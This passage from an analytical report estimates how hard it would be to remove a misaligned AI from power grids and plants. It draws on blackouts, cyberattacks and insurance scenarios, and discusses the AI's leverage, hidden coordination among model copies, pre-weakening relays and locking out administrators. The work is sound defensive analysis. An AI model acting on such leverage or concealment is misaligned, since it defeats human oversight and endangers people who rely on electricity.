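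The six hours before power was restored matter more for leverage than the months of extra work that followed. The attackers lost control of the supply that evening. The companies' distrust made more work for them afterward, but their customers had electricity. A utility that removed an AI might also spend months checking its software, which would be tedious and expensive. But if customers have power in the meantime, the checking is a weak reason to keep the AI.

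The Ukrainian companies had some advantages. They distributed power but did not have to balance the national grid, which was still running, so their crews were reconnecting customers to a live supply. The weather was unusually warm for December, and hospitals in the area had backup generators. SANS praised the crews but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. In December 2016 a second attack, on a transmission substation, cut power to part of Kyiv. The rest of the grid was again still working, and crews restored supply by hand in a little over an hour.

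Manual switching also requires switches that people can operate. Substations generally have local controls, but in some newer ones these are mainly a computer screen, which doesn't help if people distrust the software behind it. A utility can check whether manual switching works by sending a crew to each important substation to open and close a breaker without using the network.

### Restarting under attack

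In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, began a programme called RADICS to help engineers restore power within a week of a cyberattack that had overwhelmed the utilities' own ability to recover. DARPA held exercises on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York, where it could use real substation equipment on a small grid separate from the public one. In the November 2018 exercise, the simulated blackout had already lasted weeks, so crews could not count on charged batteries. They had to bring power from black-start generators to important buildings while another team interfered with their equipment.

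This comes closer than an ordinary storm drill to removing an AI that resists, because the crews could not trust a screen to show the true state of a breaker and their progress could be undone. DARPA's researchers responded by developing separate sensors and emergency communication networks, so that engineers could check the grid without relying on the utility's own systems. The crews got power flowing, but a small test grid has far fewer islands and customers than a regional restart would involve. The exercises are therefore better evidence for keeping independent instruments than for any estimate of how long a real recovery would take.

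### What an island needs

People might also remove an AI from one area by disconnecting that area from the rest of the grid. The resulting island needs enough generation for its own demand, plus reserves in case it loses its largest unit. Meeting these needs gets harder as the island gets smaller. A 500-megawatt unit is 0.2 per cent of a 250,000-megawatt interconnection but 17 per cent of a 3,000-megawatt island.

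An island also needs a generator in isochronous mode or a grid-forming inverter to set the frequency. A grid-forming inverter produces its own steady alternating voltage, while most solar inverters follow the grid's voltage and switch off if it disappears. The island needs local reactive power to control voltage. Its relays need settings suited to a small grid, because short circuits there may draw too little current for the usual settings to detect. To reconnect the island, operators have to close the breaker when the voltage waves on the two sides are in step, as they do when joining islands in a black start.

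Early on 24 February 2022, Ukraine and Moldova disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grids for a planned three-day test. Russia invaded a few hours later, and they never reconnected to its grid. They ran as an island for 20 days, until engineers joined them to the continental European grid on 16 March, about a year earlier than planned. The war reduced demand, which left more generation in reserve, but it also damaged lines and endangered the people repairing them.

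Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ran their grids by themselves for a little over a day in February 2025, and customers kept their power throughout. The three countries left the Russian-controlled system on 8 February, operators tested their control of frequency, and the grids joined continental Europe through Poland on 9 February. The countries had prepared for years and had installed synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that steady the frequency and voltage without generating energy. Direct-current cables still connected them to Finland and Sweden.

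In both cases the operators were cut off from neighbouring grids but still had their control software. The Ukrainian distribution companies that lost their software in 2015 could still connect to a live grid. No well-documented case exists of operators running a national grid for weeks with neither control software nor a neighbouring grid to connect to. They might have to do so if they had to remove the same distrusted AI from every control room in an interconnection.

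### Microgrids

A microgrid is a small power network, such as one serving a campus or a military base, that can disconnect from the main grid and supply itself. After Hurricane Sandy cut off its utility supply in 2012, Princeton University ran much of its campus from its own gas turbine and switched off less important loads. In October 2019, a utility shut off power across much of northern California to avoid starting wildfires. The Blue Lake Rancheria, a Native American community there, kept its microgrid running, sold fuel to the public and gave rooms to people who depended on medical equipment.

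Microgrids supply only a small share of demand, but they can power the services people need most, such as hospitals, water pumps and telephone exchanges. If those services keep running, a government can more easily accept a blackout of a few days in the rest of a region while people remove an AI.

In *Surfing the Wave*, Stockton (2025) recommends that the United States build microgrids to protect important civilian and military sites, and that these microgrids use AI. AI could make them more efficient and better at withstanding a human attack, but it would also make them a weaker defence against a misaligned AI if the same model ran the main grid. A hospital microgrid has few enough generators and switches for conventional automation to run it, so its owner could avoid this risk without losing much.

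### Norsk Hydro in 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks computer files until the owner pays, spread through the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. The company did not pay. It disconnected its plants from the affected networks and ran many of them by hand.

Aluminium smelting seems the most fragile process, but it did well. Security Affairs reports that the potlines, the rows of smelting cells that have to run day and night, went into manual mode. According to Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro*, the smelting business produced close to its normal output, though with a lot of extra labour. The ransomware had not directly affected the control systems, but Insurance Journal's *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack* (2019) reports that the company kept its smelters partly manual to prevent the infection from reaching them.

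The worst-hit business was Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium into shapes for carmakers, builders and others. Norsk Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* reports that trouble connecting to production systems temporarily stopped several plants. The business was back to half its capacity within days but only about 85 per cent of normal output after five weeks, according to Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019). If output rose steadily in between, the business lost roughly 11 days' production over that period.

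A smelter makes much the same thing every day, while workers at an extrusion plant need to know what each customer ordered. The difference in how the two coped suggests that a company can depend heavily on software that doesn't control any equipment. An AI that scheduled production and kept the records might be harder to do without than one that adjusted the furnace, even though the second sounds more dangerous.

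### Stopping a chemical plant and running one

People can often stop an industrial process much faster than they can get it running without its usual systems. When ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's office computers in May 2021, the company shut down its 5,500-mile fuel pipeline in about 15 minutes. It did not restart the main system for five days, though it ran some sections by hand in the meantime. Chemical plants also have shutdown procedures that operators practise, and a safety instrumented system that can act if the operators do not.

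Running a chemical plant by hand for weeks is much harder. A large process unit can have hundreds of control loops. If 300 loops each needed attention every 10 minutes, somebody would have to check one every two seconds. Operators usually leave the ordinary controllers on and choose the set points themselves, putting only a few loops into full manual control. If an AI only chose set points, removing it would leave operators working this way, as they already do at many plants.

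The distillation column at ENEOS Materials is a harder case, because its only fallback is the ageing operators who used to set the valves by hand. If they all retired, the company could still stop the column safely but might be unable to run it without the AI. The AI would then have leverage equal to the value of the product lost while the column was stopped. If many plants making an essential chemical, such as the chlorine used to treat drinking water, were in the same position, stopping them could cause a public emergency, not just a loss for one company.

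### How quickly skills fade

Staff turnover would add to the loss of manual skills that CISA warns about. NERC expects the industry to struggle to find and keep skilled workers as experienced people leave. If 8 per cent of a control room's staff left each year, about 43 per cent of those who had worked there before an AI was introduced would remain after ten years.

There is little direct evidence on how well grid operators retain manual skills, but pilots are a reasonable comparison. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and handling the controls were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and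 working out which instrument had failed.

If grid operators are similar, crews will still be able to close a breaker after years of automation, but control room staff may struggle to decide which one to close. The Ukrainian and Norwegian cases mainly tested the manual skills, which last. An AI that took over the decisions would erode the staff's ability to make them, and a drill in which staff follow a written list of switching steps would not reveal the loss.

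A medical study suggests that operators could lose their manual skills quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found the type of growth they were looking for in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Even so, a utility should not assume it has a decade before skills begin to fade.

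The operators who have kept these skills are usually the ones who still use them. Regular shifts without the AI would keep people in practice better than an annual course, though dispatch would be somewhat worse on those days. A utility that can't accept this even on a quiet Sunday in April already depends on the AI.

### Millions of solar panels and batteries

A dispatcher can phone a hundred power stations but not the owner of every solar installation. Stockton counts more than five million solar-powered systems in the United States and cites a projection that small energy resources of all kinds would reach about 380 gigawatts of capacity in 2025. Visiting five million solar systems would take 10,000 technicians 25 days if each technician visited 20 a day.

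Usually nobody would have to visit them. An attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 damaged control equipment at renewable energy sites. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the sites kept producing power although the network operator could neither monitor nor control them. Home solar systems can also run on settings stored in the inverter. If people cut an AI's link to devices like these, most would probably keep running on their own, but grid operators could no longer coordinate them. CAISO's reserves could cover the loss of the Californian home batteries described earlier.

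Uncontrolled devices cause more trouble when there is too much power. On a sunny spring afternoon with low demand, operators may need to reduce solar output, and they cannot do that by telephone. They can ask owners over the radio to switch off their panels, but only some will hear and comply. They can also disconnect whole neighbourhoods, but this removes the customers along with the solar power. As solar capacity grows, the grid will be difficult to run safely for more hours of the year if operators cannot control small devices remotely.

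In the worst case, the AI would have changed the devices' settings before people removed it, and cutting its link would leave the bad settings in place. The manufacturer could send out corrected settings, but only if people trusted its systems. Otherwise, technicians would have to start on the 25 days of visits. Stockton argues that many scattered generators make the grid harder for an enemy to disable, but warns that a shared weakness could stop them in several regions at once. Most American states have no binding cybersecurity rules for these generators, and the companies that aggregate them often have little security expertise. OT-ISAC (2026), a group through which industrial companies share warnings, lists exposed small energy devices among the sector's problems in late 2025 and early 2026.

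Engineers can reduce this risk by giving each device limits that no remote command can change and safe settings that it returns to when it loses contact. Without such limits, an AI at an aggregator or inverter manufacturer could be harder to remove than one in a grid control room. The control room has a backup centre, certified operators and substations that crews can reach within hours, whereas the aggregator may have only a software team to serve several million customers.

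## What models of very large attacks imply for an AI already in charge

The harm a misaligned AI could do before people removed it depends largely on how many sites it could act at. The most useful figures come from researchers' estimates of what it would take to black out a large part of a country with a cyberattack. These researchers mostly had hostile states in mind, but an AI that already ran part of the grid would have some of what those attackers lack.

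### What a $100 billion blackout would take

In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), Matthew van der Merwe of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimates that an AI-enabled cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of economic damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

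The estimate implies a cost of about $143 per person per day without power, since 100 million people for seven days is 700 million person-days. The comparison with past attacks also seems to use person-days. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 56,000 customer-days, and 700 million is about 12,000 times as many. The blackout would be only about 440 times as large by the number of people alone. Most of the difficulty might therefore be in keeping the power off.

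Van der Merwe considered two ways to reach that scale. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. He found no single technical bottleneck in either. The main constraint was organisational, because attackers would have to combine several kinds of expertise and attack dozens to hundreds of targets. Knake likewise thought a major attack would need a team with a wide range of skills, working for many months or even years. The US grid has about 3,300 utilities.

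GovAI suggests that the most capable states may already be able to carry out very large attacks, but fear of retaliation holds them back outside a war. Events so far fit that view. According to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, China's intrusions into critical American infrastructure have caused no outages, while the United States reportedly switched power off and on in Venezuela during its January 2026 raid to capture Nicolás Maduro.

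Reaching dozens of sites is also not enough by itself. *Nation State Threats*, by the North American grid reliability organisation MRO, describes a coordinated attack on 30 small generation facilities that ruined key equipment at one of them. This appears to be the December 2025 attack in Poland, when the renewable sites kept producing power.

### The Lloyd's scenario

The best-known earlier scenario is *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. In it, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people in fifteen states and Washington DC lose power. About half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. The US economy loses $243 billion over five years, or just over $1 trillion in the most extreme version, in which 100 generators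 are damaged. Lloyd's intended the scenario as a stress test for insurers and called it improbable.

Two details matter for an AI operator. The attackers get into more than 100 sites, but protective relays make the attack unworkable at 57 per cent of the control rooms. The blackout also lasts longer because power companies are reluctant to reconnect their generators until they know what damaged the others.

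Critics have called the scenario both too severe and too mild. Johansmeyer (2025) notes in *Lights Out* that the 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. He doubts that doubling the number of people affected would multiply the loss more than 24 times. Control-system specialist Joe Weiss argues in Control Global's *The technical limitations of the Lloyd's Cyber report* that the grid recovered within days in 2003 because the generators were undamaged. With 50 generators broken, he thinks it would be very unlikely to recover even in a few weeks.

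Dividing each cost by the number of person-days settles part of this dispute. The table assumes that people were without power for an average of one day in 2003.

| Event or scenario | People | Average days without power | Cost | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | 50 million | 1 | $4–10 billion | $80–200 |
| Lloyd's, direct loss of business revenue | 93 million | 3.8 | $61 billion | $173 |
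| Lloyd's, lost economic output over five years | 93 million | 3.8 | $243 billion | $690 |
| GovAI | 100 million | 7 | $100 billion | $143 |

Johansmeyer's comparison leaves out how long the power was off. With duration included, Lloyd's estimate of direct losses is in line with the 2003 blackout, and only the five-year figure looks high. That figure depends on strong assumptions, such as a complete halt to exports from the affected areas during the outage. GovAI's estimate is close to the more conservative estimates.

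Broken generators could take many months to repair or replace, as Weiss says, but customers can get power back sooner if other power stations have spare capacity. In July they might not have enough, and the Lloyd's scenario includes weeks of rolling blackouts.

A later British scenario is closer to the case of an AI operator because the attacker relies on an insider, and an AI in a control room would already have an insider's access. In *Integrated Infrastructure Cyber Resiliency in Society*, from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, a hostile state bribes a disgruntled electrical engineer to help it take over part of the power network. Silicon UK reported that the losses could reach £442 billion over five years.

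### The claim about nine substations

If a few failures could black out the whole country, coordination would be much less of an obstacle than GovAI suggests. *U.S. Risks National Blackout From Small-Scale Attack* (Smith, 2014), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that an unpublished FERC analysis had found that losing nine of the country's 55,000 substations on a very hot day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout lasting weeks or months.

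Outsiders have been unable to check this finding properly because FERC did not publish the analysis. Physics Today's *Tighter control of grid security information urged* (2014) describes it as a leaked modelling study and reports that the Energy Department's inspector general thought it should have been classified. FERC's acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, criticised the Wall Street Journal for printing the story, according to Courthouse News' *FERC Blasts WSJ for Reporting Blackout Risk*, but her objection to publication does not show that the finding was wrong.

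It is easier to believe that such a blackout could start than that it would last for months. The N-1 rule does not prepare a grid to lose several major substations at once, so a very large cascade is plausible. But most of the equipment would survive, and operators have usually restarted intact grids within hours or days. The long delays would be in places that could get power only through a wrecked substation. The main reason to doubt a quick recovery is that nobody has restarted a whole American interconnection without help from a neighbouring grid.

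Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that assessments of threats to the grid disagree partly because of improvised modelling methods and data errors. One example is a 2026 model by the security company Centrii, which estimates that an attack on grid batteries in Texas could affect 30 million people and cost $12 billion to $65 billion, according to Batteries International. But Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* notes that the same document gives two estimates of how many battery units the attack would need to compromise, one about a hundred times the other. Estimates of a blackout's cost are therefore more reliable than estimates of the smallest attack that could cause one.

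### What an AI operator would already have

These attack studies do not cover an AI that utilities have put in charge, so the comparison below is inference from them.

| What limits an outside attacker | AI at one regional operator | Same model at many utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in unnoticed | Already inside | Already inside at each utility |
| Learning how the system works | Knows its own area | Each copy knows its own area |
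| Different vendors' equipment | Little obstacle in its own area | Little obstacle where copies already use the local software |
| Separate owners | Still a strong limit | A weaker limit if many owners give the model similar authority |
| Independent protection | Remains | Remains, unless the model helped to design it |
| Human crews | Neighbours can send help | Every utility needs help at once |
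| Acting at many sites together | Mostly impossible | Possible, if the copies agree and stay hidden |

In the Lloyd's scenario, hackers spend months studying the grid and then have to stay hidden inside it. An AI operator would learn the same things as part of its job, and its presence on the network would be expected.

An AI already in charge would also face fewer human checks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between an attacker and the physical effects, and as a source of resilience during and after an attack. Replacing those operators with an AI would remove the barrier for the AI and for any outsider who deceived it.

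Already being in charge could make the most difference at companies that manage many small solar and wind plants from one place. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2021) rates an attack through large numbers of small devices as technically very difficult, because the attacker has to take over and control so many at the same time. An AI that ran such a company's platform would routinely control all of the company's devices at once.

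The threat of retaliation would also deter an AI less than it deters a state, if the AI expected to be removed anyway. A government can threaten another state with sanctions or bombing, but the most it can do to an AI is remove it, stop using its other copies and perhaps cut off its power.

### What would still limit it

An AI in a balancing authority's control room could tell a power station to change its output, but it would not control the station itself, because the owner has its own control system, staff and protection equipment. To damage generators on the scale of the Lloyd's scenario, the AI would also need authority inside many power stations, which different companies would have to grant.

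Relays would protect equipment from an AI's commands just as they would from an attacker's. If Lloyd's 57 per cent applied to an AI with access to 100 control rooms, the AI could cause damage through only 43 of them. That percentage is an assumption in a scenario, so it is weak evidence of how well real relays protect equipment. But an AI that had helped set the relays and weakened the protection at those sites beforehand might be able to cause damage through nearly all of them. An AI's role in setting relays may therefore matter more than its access to control rooms.

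Distrust could slow the recovery, as it does in the Lloyd's scenario, because plant owners might refuse to reconnect until they knew what the AI had altered. A trusted record of settings, kept where the AI could not change it, would shorten this delay considerably. Without one, the AI could cause a long blackout with little physical damage.

### One regional operator

An AI in one control room might be able to start a very large blackout, but it would struggle to sustain one. The 2003 cascade began in one utility's area and cut off power to about 50 million people. GovAI's figures imply that a day without power for that many people would cost about $7 billion, close to the $10 billion attacks that GovAI considers qualitatively easier. The AI would need luck to cause a blackout that large, though, because it could not reliably predict how far the failure would spread.

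Keeping those people without power for a week would be much harder. Neighbouring control rooms would still be run by people, or at least by something other than this AI, and could supply power for the restart. Crews could also take over the substations in the AI's area. By the second day, the AI would probably have lost its role.

Without a cascade, the blackout would be much smaller. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a model of a highly capable group attacking a single large utility. About a million customers lose power, and the grid loses 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand. If each customer represents 2.5 people, a week-long outage would cost about $2.5 billion. That would be a disaster for the region, but a government could bear the loss if removing the AI required it.

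Texas would be a worse case because ERCOT balances a whole interconnection. At the same cost per person, a week without power for 30 million people comes to $30 billion. An AI at ERCOT would still depend on other companies' power stations and lines, and those companies could refuse its instructions.

### One model at many utilities

Without a cascade, an attacker would have to take down 40 utilities of that size to black out 100 million people. GovAI's coordination problem would be a serious obstacle for an outsider attacking all 40. It would be a much smaller obstacle for a model that all 40 had given authority over their grids, because each copy would already have local access and knowledge, and the utilities would have dealt with the differences between vendors when they installed it.

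The copies would still have to act together. Separate control-room networks would make it hard for the copies to communicate. They might reach the same decision without communicating, because identical copies would tend to reason alike, but each would have different data, instructions and experience. Some might act at the wrong time or keep doing their jobs. A partial attack would alert people everywhere while many grids were still running and could help restart the others.

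More copies also give people more chances to discover that the AI is misaligned. If each of the 40 copies independently has a 2 per cent chance of revealing this before it acts, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, because a model that hides its goals well at one utility would probably hide them well at the others.

A discovery at one utility helps others only if they hear about it. In the Lloyd's scenario, several power companies notice unusual network traffic and clean their machines, but they do not tell each other, partly to protect their reputations. A utility whose AI did something strange might also reset it without telling anyone. Mandatory reporting of such incidents could make the large number of copies a disadvantage for the AI rather than an advantage.

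Even after a warning, removing the model everywhere could be slow. Suppose the country has ten specialist teams, and each needs three days to return a control room to ordinary software. They could remove the AI from one utility in three days, but removing it from 40 would take 12 days. During that time, the remaining copies might detect the plan to remove them and could still act. Utilities also send crews to help each other after storms, but they could spare far fewer if they all had the same problem. Copies of one model could therefore have much more leverage than the same number of unrelated models, even if each copy controlled only its own utility.

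*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) retells the closest published scenario to this one, a story by Kalra and Boudreaux in which organisations rapidly adopt a security AI because it greatly reduces security incidents. The AI then begins to treat human delays as a risk and locks administrators out. People take systems offline, but the AI is hard to remove because it is embedded in backups and in firmware (the software built into devices). It is only pursuing security too far, with no plan to seize power.

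The *Playbook* estimates the damage by analogy with Hurricane Maria, which cost Puerto Rico about $90 billion in 2017. That figure probably overstates the harm from a lockout, because the hurricane destroyed power lines and buildings, while the AI in the story leaves them intact. The cost of a lockout would depend on how quickly people could install clean software. Recovery could still take months if they had to replace the devices.

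Utilities now use shared models mainly for advice, so none of this could happen today on the scale GovAI describes. Regulators could keep it that way by extending the N-1 rule to software. They would require each grid to withstand every copy of one model failing or misbehaving at once, and would limit how much generation and demand those copies could control without approval. A sensible starting limit would be the largest sudden loss for which operators already hold reserves. It would apply to all the model's copies combined, however many companies owned them.
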